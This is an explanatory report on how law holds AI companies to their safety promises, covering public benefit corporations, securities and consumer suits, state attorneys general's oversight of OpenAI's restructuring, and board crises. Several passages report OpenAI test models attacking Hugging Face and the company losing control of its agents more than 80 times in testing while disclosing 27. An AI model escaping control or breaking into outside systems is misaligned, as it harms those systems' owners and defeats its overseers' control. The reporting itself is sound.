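MPower's stockholders were worried about their own stakes, not students, so the case doesn't settle whether a stockholder could win by showing that directors had neglected the public benefit.

The public benefit report that section 366 requires may be easier to enforce. The minimum holding applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so as the law is worded, a stockholder with one share could sue a company that never issued the report. The report must also include "objective factual information", and a false factual statement is a much stronger basis for a lawsuit than a failure to live up to an ideal.

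Members of the public have no claim under these sections, so they have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Families who have sued OpenAI over suicides have mostly brought claims of this kind, which do not depend on what the company promised.

### Directors who put a mission first

In an ordinary corporation, by contrast, stockholders can sue directors for putting a mission ahead of profit. The best-known example involves craigslist, a website that carries most of its classified ads for free. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran the company and owned most of it. eBay bought 28.4 percent in 2004, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the case, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

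After eBay started a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that deters anyone from building up a large stake by threatening to dilute it. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service mission after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs.

The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled craigslist's stockholder rights plan in 2010. The judge admired the directors' wish to serve communities, but held that they had to promote the value of the company's shares because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay as a stockholder. He would not accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" sought not to maximise the company's value.

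The word "admittedly" is important. The judge explained that, in everyday decisions, courts will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture eventually benefits stockholders. Alphabet's directors could therefore delay a dangerous Google model on the plausible ground that a disaster would ruin the company. Their legal position would be weaker if they said they were sacrificing stockholders' money for humanity.

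PBC directors can say that openly. The legal form thus protects directors who choose safety quite well, but it gives outsiders little power over directors who don't.

### When a safety statement misleads investors

A securities suit is about whether a company told investors the truth, so a company can win one even if its product is dangerous. Investors who allege fraud must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, and that they relied on it and lost money. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. If the registration statement for a public offering contains a material error, people who buy shares in the offering generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

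Puffery is too vague to be material. Risk warnings can help a company's defence, but a warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. If Anthropic's ability to measure alignment had already declined badly when it warned investors that this "may" happen, stockholders could sue over the word "may".

Massey Energy, an American coal company, made both vague and precise claims about safety. After a fire killed two of its miners in 2006, it told investors that safety came first and production second. It also reported how many injuries kept miners off work or on restricted duties for every 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. That September Massey corrected its figures:

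| Year | Injury rate first reported | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 |
| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 |

The corrected rate for 2009 was about 40 percent higher than the one investors had seen. One miner told investigators that Massey would "just pay guys to sit in the bathhouse" instead of recording their injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Won't Dismiss Massey Shareholder Suit Over Safety* (2012).

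In *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, Massey argued that investors could have looked up its safety violations on a government website. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, refused to dismiss the case. She found that the investors had adequately alleged that the injury rates were false when Massey published them. She also thought Massey's frequent use of the rates showed how important it considered them. The company's new owner settled for $265 million in 2014, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors. The settlement compensated people who had lost money on the stock, not the miners' families.

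After the explosion, Massey Energy made both kinds of claim in one statement. It said safety would remain its "top priority every day", which is almost impossible to disprove. It also said its injury rate had been better than the industry average in 17 of the past 19 years, which anyone with the right records could check.

Courts drew a similar line in two cases against BP. The first followed leaks from its Alaskan pipelines in 2006. A federal appeals court let investors sue over specific statements about corrosion but not over the chief executive's praise of BP's "world class" monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*.

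The other case followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers. In *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, Judge Ellison (2012) let some claims go ahead. The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit Though Narrowed Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012) reports that these included claims about BP's ability to respond to a spill and its denial that it retaliated against workers who raised safety concerns. But he treated general statements about corporate culture as "corporate cheerleading", according to Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations*. He also held that a forecast could not support a claim unless the company had worded it as a guarantee.

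The table adds two later cases, from A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022) and Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities*. All of these rulings decided whether a suit could go ahead, not whether the company had committed fraud.

| Company | Wording that could support a suit | Wording that could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
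| Massey Energy | Numerical injury rates | The judge dismissed nothing at this stage |
| BP, pipeline leaks | Specific statements about corrosion; compliance with environmental law | "World class" corrosion monitoring and leak detection |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon | Ability to respond to a spill; denial of retaliation | General statements about corporate culture |
| Peabody, mine fire | Statements about the fire | Vague or forward-looking statements and opinions |
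| Anadarko, oil and gas accidents | Almost none about compliance | Compliance with safety rules, including what the company said it believed |

The pipeline and Anadarko rulings are hard to reconcile, because both companies had said they believed they were complying with the law. The Supreme Court clarified the rule in 2015, between the two rulings. Since then, a sincere statement of belief has usually been protected unless it misleads by leaving something out, such as a contrary warning from the company's own lawyers. An AI company that says it believes its model is safe gets the same protection, but could lose it by hiding a bad test result.

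A broad assurance can also mislead if the company has specific evidence against it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Its reviewers had already concluded that part of the flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed four months after the first. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges without admitting or denying them.

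The evidence of harm doesn't have to be statistically conclusive. The drug company Matrixx dismissed reports that its cold remedy could destroy people's sense of smell. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously let investors sue, rejecting the company's argument that a handful of reports could not be material. The ruling could matter for AI, where the most worrying incidents are still too rare for good statistics.

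### Three claims by AI companies

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) promises that "our safety always remains ahead." This is an aspiration, and a court would probably call it puffery. The word "always" sounds like a guarantee, which might help an investor under Ellison's approach, but without a published measure, the investor would struggle to prove that safety had fallen behind.

When OpenAI answered the attorneys general in June 2026, it said of AI, "We work every day to safely bring its benefits to people," according to Today.az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general over safety* (2026). Grammatically, this is a statement of fact about OpenAI's present practice, but it is about as hard to disprove as Massey's "top priority every day". Investors could far more easily challenge OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alerts. If OpenAI's logs showed that staff were routinely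 ignoring such alerts when it announced the rule, investors could argue that the announcement misled them.

OpenAI's published claim that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyberattack tests is the easiest of these claims to sue over. It would be false if the real result was lower, and it could mislead if OpenAI ran the test several times and reported only the best score. But if the figure is accurate, investors can't sue merely because 91.5 percent is too low.

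A company that publishes precise safety results therefore takes on more legal risk than one that says only that it cares about safety. Careful lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer statement unless a law requires precise results. This is a drawback of relying on securities suits, although investors can also press for those results before they buy.

### Consumers and the states

Consumer-protection law applies to what companies tell customers. State laws vary, but an attorney general usually doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive or that a particular customer relied on its claim. The company can still argue in its defence that the claim was puffery.

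On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry by 42 states. Stan reports that the subpoena demanded records on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, personal and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena also covered "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

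Nearly everything on that list concerns harm to users rather than catastrophe or loss of control. An inquiry is not an accusation, but the states can subpoena internal documents. They may therefore be able to compare what OpenAI told the public about teenagers with what its staff knew, which an ordinary customer could not do before suing.

On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of deceptive trade practices and of playing down ChatGPT's dangers. The suit has ten counts and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). The state had earlier widened its investigation to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI,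 Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

Later that month Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, keep minors off the service, and bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. "Stop calling it safe," he said in a video quoted in Stan (2026). In the motion, he argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and has asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

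Uthmeier also cited the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which stretches a consumer case to cover loss of control. The incidents bear on whether OpenAI develops AI carefully, but they are weaker evidence that it misled people about ChatGPT, unless its claims about ChatGPT covered that kind of danger.

No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported by early December. If the judge grants the motion, he or she will have to decide what counts as misrepresenting safety, because Florida's rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. A ban on the word "safe" would be easy to enforce but would not change the product. A ban on false safety claims would be more useful, but the court would need a standard for deciding which claims are false.

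## How State Attorneys General Handled OpenAI's Conversion

Any state's attorney general can sue a company that misleads consumers, as Florida's did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have further power over OpenAI because they supervise charities, including its nonprofit. OpenAI therefore needed to satisfy them when it set out in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of its business. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan, and OpenAI accepted 20 conditions in return.

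### Why the state supervises charities

English law gave the Crown's attorney general the job of protecting a charity's beneficiaries, who can rarely sue for themselves, and American states kept the arrangement. A California statute gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for making charities follow their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. The attorney general relied on this statute in the 2025 memorandum. It also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco.

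Attorneys general can demand a charity's records and can ask a court to block a transfer, recover misused assets or remove directors. They usually can't forbid a transaction themselves, although many sales of nonprofit hospitals in California need the attorney general's consent. Threatening to sue can be nearly as effective as forbidding a transaction when the charity is in a hurry, as OpenAI was. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that investors had made their latest funding conditional on "near-term structure changes".

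Private citizens can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, known as relator status. Elon Musk asked for it, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office turned him down in April 2025.

### A hospital, a college and Blue Cross

California courts have sometimes held charities strictly to the words of their purpose. In the early 1960s most of the trustees of a Los Angeles college of osteopathy decided to turn it into an ordinary medical school, and the dissenting trustees sued. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let the case go ahead, which ended the rule that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. It also held that, if the dissenters could prove their facts, the majority was misusing assets meant for teaching osteopathy. Both kinds of school train doctors, so the case depended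 heavily on the word "osteopathic". The ruling didn't save the college, which became part of the University of California the next year.

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) is closer to OpenAI's situation. The nonprofit that owned a Los Angeles hospital leased it to a for-profit operator and planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor neighbourhoods. A state appeals court ruled that the nonprofit could not stop running a hospital and run clinics instead, whatever else its articles of incorporation allowed. The judges did not have to decide whether the clinics would do more good.

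The disputes over the Blue Cross conversions of the 1990s were mostly about money. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. It argued at first that it owed the public nothing because it was still a nonprofit. Regulators and legislators disagreed, and in 1996 Blue Cross of California endowed two health foundations with more than $3 billion. Missouri's Blue Cross plan also moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary. A judge found that it had exceeded its powers as a nonprofit, and the eventual settlement created another large health foundation.

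The hospital ruling protected the charity's purpose, whereas the Blue Cross settlements let investors take over the original activity and kept its value for charity. Only a ruling like the hospital's would help a charity that exists to keep control of something dangerous.

OpenAI's purpose is also much less specific than running a hospital. Anyone can see whether a hospital is open, but OpenAI's directors could argue that medical research grants help to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. A judge following *Queen of Angels* might have looked at what OpenAI had told the public, including its earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI. It is uncertain whether a court would have applied California's cases to a Delaware corporation. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the question was not worth arguing about while the two sides were cooperating.

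### From the December 2024 plan to the agreements

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Like the owners of Queen of Angels, OpenAI proposed to hand its central activity to a for-profit company and use the proceeds for other charitable work.

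OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure because its mission required far more money than donors would give. Its lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3 had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Google had committed to spend $75 billion on AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would control AGI.

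This is a serious argument, since a nonprofit that controls a failing laboratory has little influence over AGI. But OpenAI was also telling a regulator that it had to change its structure because investors wanted it to, which supports a criticism by Lévesque (2026). *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which she wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the leading AI companies all resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure.

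OpenAI's opponents wanted different outcomes. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets and give them to charities independent of OpenAI. This was roughly the Blue Cross solution. Not For Private Gain, which published an open letter later that month, wanted the nonprofit to keep control rather than be paid to give it up.

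OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. Fortune (2025) reported that the company partly wanted to signal that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", but said the timing suggested that the commission had a purpose beyond philanthropy. One member, Robert Ross, had run The California Endowment, one of the two foundations that Blue Cross had funded.

On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the petition opposed a conversion that was no longer planned. They said the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the business, which it had received for fair value in 2019 and never diverted. They compared the arrangement to Mozilla's, in which a foundation owns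 the company that makes the Firefox browser.

That was a good answer to the petition's claim that the nonprofit would lose all control, but it was less convincing on the precedents. The lawyers distinguished cases about fraudulent telemarketing and about charities whose assets went to their own members. They dismissed the health conversions because the state had relied on statutes specific to health facilities. They did not discuss *Holt* or *Queen of Angels*, under which a charity could breach its trust by doing worthy work outside its purpose.

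Not For Private Gain compared the final arrangement with what came before. Its conclusions are those of a campaign group, but most of the facts behind them come from OpenAI's own documents and announcements.

| Question | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security issues |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
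| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Not beyond those powers |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The group called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but said it still went against the charity's mission. It particularly regretted that the nonprofit had lost the right to govern AGI.

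It also worried about the warrant, which gives the nonprofit extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A stake of 26 percent worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the target is roughly:

$130 billion ÷ 0.26 × 10 = $5 trillion

The share price would have to grow by about 17 percent a year to reach the warrant's target in time. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when it decides whether to release a model. The nonprofit's ordinary shares already give it such a reason, but they gain or lose value gradually, whereas the warrant pays nothing if the price falls just short of the target.

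### What OpenAI agreed to

California and Delaware announced the results of their reviews on October 28, 2025. OpenAI had signed a memorandum with California the day before, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same conditions. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. She said she had focused on keeping safety ahead of profit, keeping the nonprofit in control and making sure it was treated fairly.

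The main terms vary a lot in how far the public can check them.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Can the public check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit, which must approve any change in writing | Yes, in the certificates of incorporation |
| Directors' duty | PBC directors consider only the mission on "safety and security issues" | The clause, but not the directors' reasons |
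| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | It belongs to the nonprofit, has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, and can halt releases | Only in part; the contract is unpublished |
| OpenAI Charter | The PBC publishes it as the principles for carrying out the mission | Yes |
| Boards | The SSC's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only the nonprofit; most PBC directors are independent | Mostly, though the PBC's board judges independence |
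| Resources | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | No; that contract is unpublished too |
| Annual reports | The PBC publishes its progress towards the mission | Yes |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, mission or voting rights, or to moving a headquarters out of the state | Usually only after the change |
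| Meetings | Senior PBC staff meet California's officials quarterly, and a nonprofit committee meets them twice a year | No |

Some of these protections are strong. If the PBC and the nonprofit disagree about resources, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC's chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the SSC's authority. California can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transactions that require notice.

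The nonprofit controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, Class N, which its board may give up. Giving them up would presumably be a change of control, so California would get its 21 days' notice, but Bonta would then have to persuade a court to stop it. Stan reports that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, which makes the question more than theoretical. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive a public offering.

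Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against removal, the others need:

66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.90, or about 90 percent of the remaining shares

The nonprofit would then choose the replacements, so outside investors could probably punish an unusually cautious director but not install a reckless one.

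The memorandum specifies no penalty for breaking its terms, but Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce them, and he reserved all his other rights. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no important facts. If he discovered an omission, he could in principle challenge the restructuring again, but undoing it would be very hard once thousands of people had bought shares.

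California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, that "safety will be prioritized" and that the company would stay in California. Six of the memorandum's nine opening recitals are about jobs, taxes and OpenAI's other benefits to the state. A state official can reasonably care about these, but they don't help most of the charity's beneficiaries, who live outside California.

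### A decision-maker without a threshold

When OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). Under the agreements, the committee can stop a release, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who does not sit on the PBC's board. The agreements do not set a threshold for stopping a release.

They do not define "safety and security" either. The memorandum refers to a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, and to a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. OpenAI has published neither. The contract must give the SSC an approval right "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was. OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta promptly, so his office may know what it covers.

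The missing definition matters because the PBC's directors have a different legal duty on safety issues, where they may not consider profit. Without a definition, it is unclear whether that duty applies when OpenAI's executives want to cut the budget for monitoring models, lobby against a safety law or sell AI to the military. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, and has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It is also unclear who classifies borderline decisions. If the PBC's executives do, the SSC may never hear of them.

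It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop a test or a training run. This uncertainty became apparent in the summer of 2026, when models still in testing attacked Hugging Face. The SSC oversees "model development and deployment", so stopping a test or a training run could count as a "mitigation measure" on a broad reading, which the purpose of the agreements supports. A company lawyer could still point out that the most drastic measure the attorneys general listed in the memorandum was halting a release.

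A threshold written into such an agreement could soon be outdated. The limit for lead in water can last for years because lead doesn't change, but a test chosen in October 2025 might have been useless by the next summer. Instead of setting a threshold, the attorneys general gave the SSC the power to be stricter than OpenAI's own thresholds. But this means outsiders can't tell when the SSC should have acted. If it approves a dangerous model after an honest review, it is hard to see which term OpenAI has broken.

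### The first year

Not For Private Gain, which studies these agreements closely, published a point-by-point assessment of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. It could confirm compliance with only five of 20 terms, including keeping the headquarters in California and leaving the Charter on the website. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", one partly met and one uncertain, and thought it too early to judge the other two.

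The SSC's power to require safeguards was also among the five, because Kolter had testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee formally requested two delays. The three potential breaches concerned the duty to consider only the mission, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors. The group's main evidence on the duty was the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, which suggest poor safety decisions but don't prove that directors were thinking about profit.

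OpenAI met one outstanding term in early September. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit now calls itself, announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board and the SSC. Christiano is an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government on AI safety. He counts as the second director who serves only the nonprofit because he attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

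The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had promised to do it and did so about six weeks before the deadline, and Christiano knows far more about the dangers than most directors would. The report card's stronger criticism is of the promise itself. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so the people who are supposed to supervise the company are mostly supervising themselves. The agreements require them to take annual training on their separate duties, and the PBC's own compliance officer helps provide that training.

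The overlap matters more for deciding which PBC directors to replace than for safety decisions, where directors on either board must consider only the mission. But several directors also have outside interests in OpenAI's business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. According to the report card, Adam D'Angelo holds equity in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. None of them is an OpenAI employee, and the PBC's board may decide that such ties do not compromise a director's judgment.

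Staffing may be a bigger problem. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone working full-time on overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. The SSC's members are part-time directors, who would struggle on their own to examine a company that runs thousands of experiments. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and the nonprofit doesn't need its own laboratory, but it does need people who can tell whether the PBC's reports are complete.

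The nonprofit's public activity fits Taylor's description. On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three grant programmes, in life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. In March it had said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5 percent of its stake, which is worth nearly $200 billion, whereas a private foundation must generally pay out about 5 percent. OpenAI's nonprofit is not subject to that rule, and the memorandum sets no minimum.

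The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish a report "at least annually." It gives no date for the first one, but the wording most naturally means by the end of October 2026. The PBC had published none by early September, and there seems to have been no news of one by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. If OpenAI has not published one, it has probably missed the term that would have been easiest to meet.

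Not For Private Gain had hoped the report would fill many of the gaps. It asked OpenAI to publish the contract language on "safety and security", explain when the SSC had used its powers, give figures for the committee's staff and budget, and say when the SSC had learned of the incidents leading up to the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to include any of this, and a report about ChatGPT's popularity and the nonprofit's grants might satisfy its wording.

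### California goes to court

California Attorney General Bonta promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. In September 2026 he began investigating the Hugging Face attack, and he served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards.

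In the most striking allegation, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. The memorandum already entitled his office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but either his office did not get what he needed from those meetings or OpenAI did not volunteer it.

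OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Pusateri has a fair point about blame, since other companies' models have also broken into outside systems, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

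Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum or of charitable duties. Yet he alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", which comes close to accusing the PBC's directors of ignoring their duty to consider only the mission. To prove that, he would have to show that the decisions concerned "safety and security issues" and what the directors had in mind when they made them. A nuisance claim depends more on what the company did and whom it endangered.

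He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger and give up profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the penalty would be trivial:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Courts can instead count how many people a misleading statement reached, which could make the total far larger. Any money taken from the Foundation would reduce the charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting, so the orders about conduct would probably benefit the public more. Through those orders, a judge could set requirements for isolating and monitoring test models, which the attorneys general left to OpenAI and its committee in 2025.

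## How boards applied the promise in a crisis

Courts and attorneys general mostly act after a crisis is over. During the crisis, a company's directors, executives and staff have to decide what its safety promise requires, often within days and without all the facts. People at OpenAI have faced such decisions at least three times since 2023, and people at Anthropic faced them in the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

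### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also wrote that they remained committed to the mission, but they did not accuse him of endangering anyone.

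On paper, OpenAI's directors had very wide discretion. Investors had no votes on the board, and the operating agreement advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The mission specified whom the directors should serve but included no guidance on when to remove a chief executive.

At least one director took the mission very literally. When senior staff warned that the firing could destroy OpenAI, Toner reportedly answered that this "would be consistent with the mission". That reading is defensible because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Sutskever later said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. A merger would have closely resembled the stop-and-assist commitment in the OpenAI Charter, though nobody seems to have invoked that commitment.

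The staff read the mission differently from the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever himself signed it. Many employees surely believed that OpenAI was good for the world, but they also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could have rebuilt much of the company itself. Altman was back after five days, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

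The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. A specific public accusation might have persuaded some of the staff to stay. The board instead said he was "not consistently candid," without telling employees what a chief executive they knew and liked had done wrong.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that trust had broken down, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the decision to fire him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. In May, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor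 and Larry Summers, replied there that the review had rejected the idea that a safety concern made the firing necessary.

Testimony in Musk's trial made it harder to separate candour from safety. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that showed a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (RTÉ). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and attributed his firing to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

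If Murati is right, her example concerns safety as well as candour, because a board can't supervise safety if the chief executive misreports which models have been reviewed. WilmerHale's finding doesn't contradict her, since it concerns the directors' motives, not whether anyone had skipped a safety step. Her example is also far easier to check than whether OpenAI was following its mission. OpenAI required a review board to assess new models, so it was possible to find out whether a model had been reviewed or was validly exempt. The directors apparently withheld such details partly to protect the people who had supplied them. If they had published even one, the argument that week would have been about a fact that could be checked.

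Altman's earlier quarrel with Toner also touched on safety. Fortune (2024) reports that he "laid into" her for co-writing a research paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. The paper praised Anthropic for holding back a model instead of joining the rush that ChatGPT started. Altman evidently thought a director should not say such things in public, but Toner was an academic researcher who had a duty to humanity but not to OpenAI's reputation.

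The witnesses never agreed on what the mission required. McCauley, former safety employee Rosie Campbell and an expert on nonprofits each suggested to the jury that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. Sutskever, whose stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, told the jury that the mission "is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), a statement Toner could also have used to defend letting the company fall apart.

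### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute, or computing power, is the scarcest resource in an AI laboratory and the one that product teams want most.

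OpenAI pledged a fifth of the chips it had secured but set no schedule for handing them over. It could have provided them all at once, a twentieth of the total each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. "Secured" might have covered only the chips it was using or also those it had on order. OpenAI has never published the total, so an outsider could not work out a fifth of it.

The words "to date" also made the pledge shrink in relation to the company. OpenAI has since reported that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured" meant the 2023 capacity, the pledge came to:

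0.2 gigawatts × 20% = 0.04 gigawatts

0.04 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2 percent of the 2025 capacity

So OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and, two years later, been giving the problem about one-fiftieth of its computing power.

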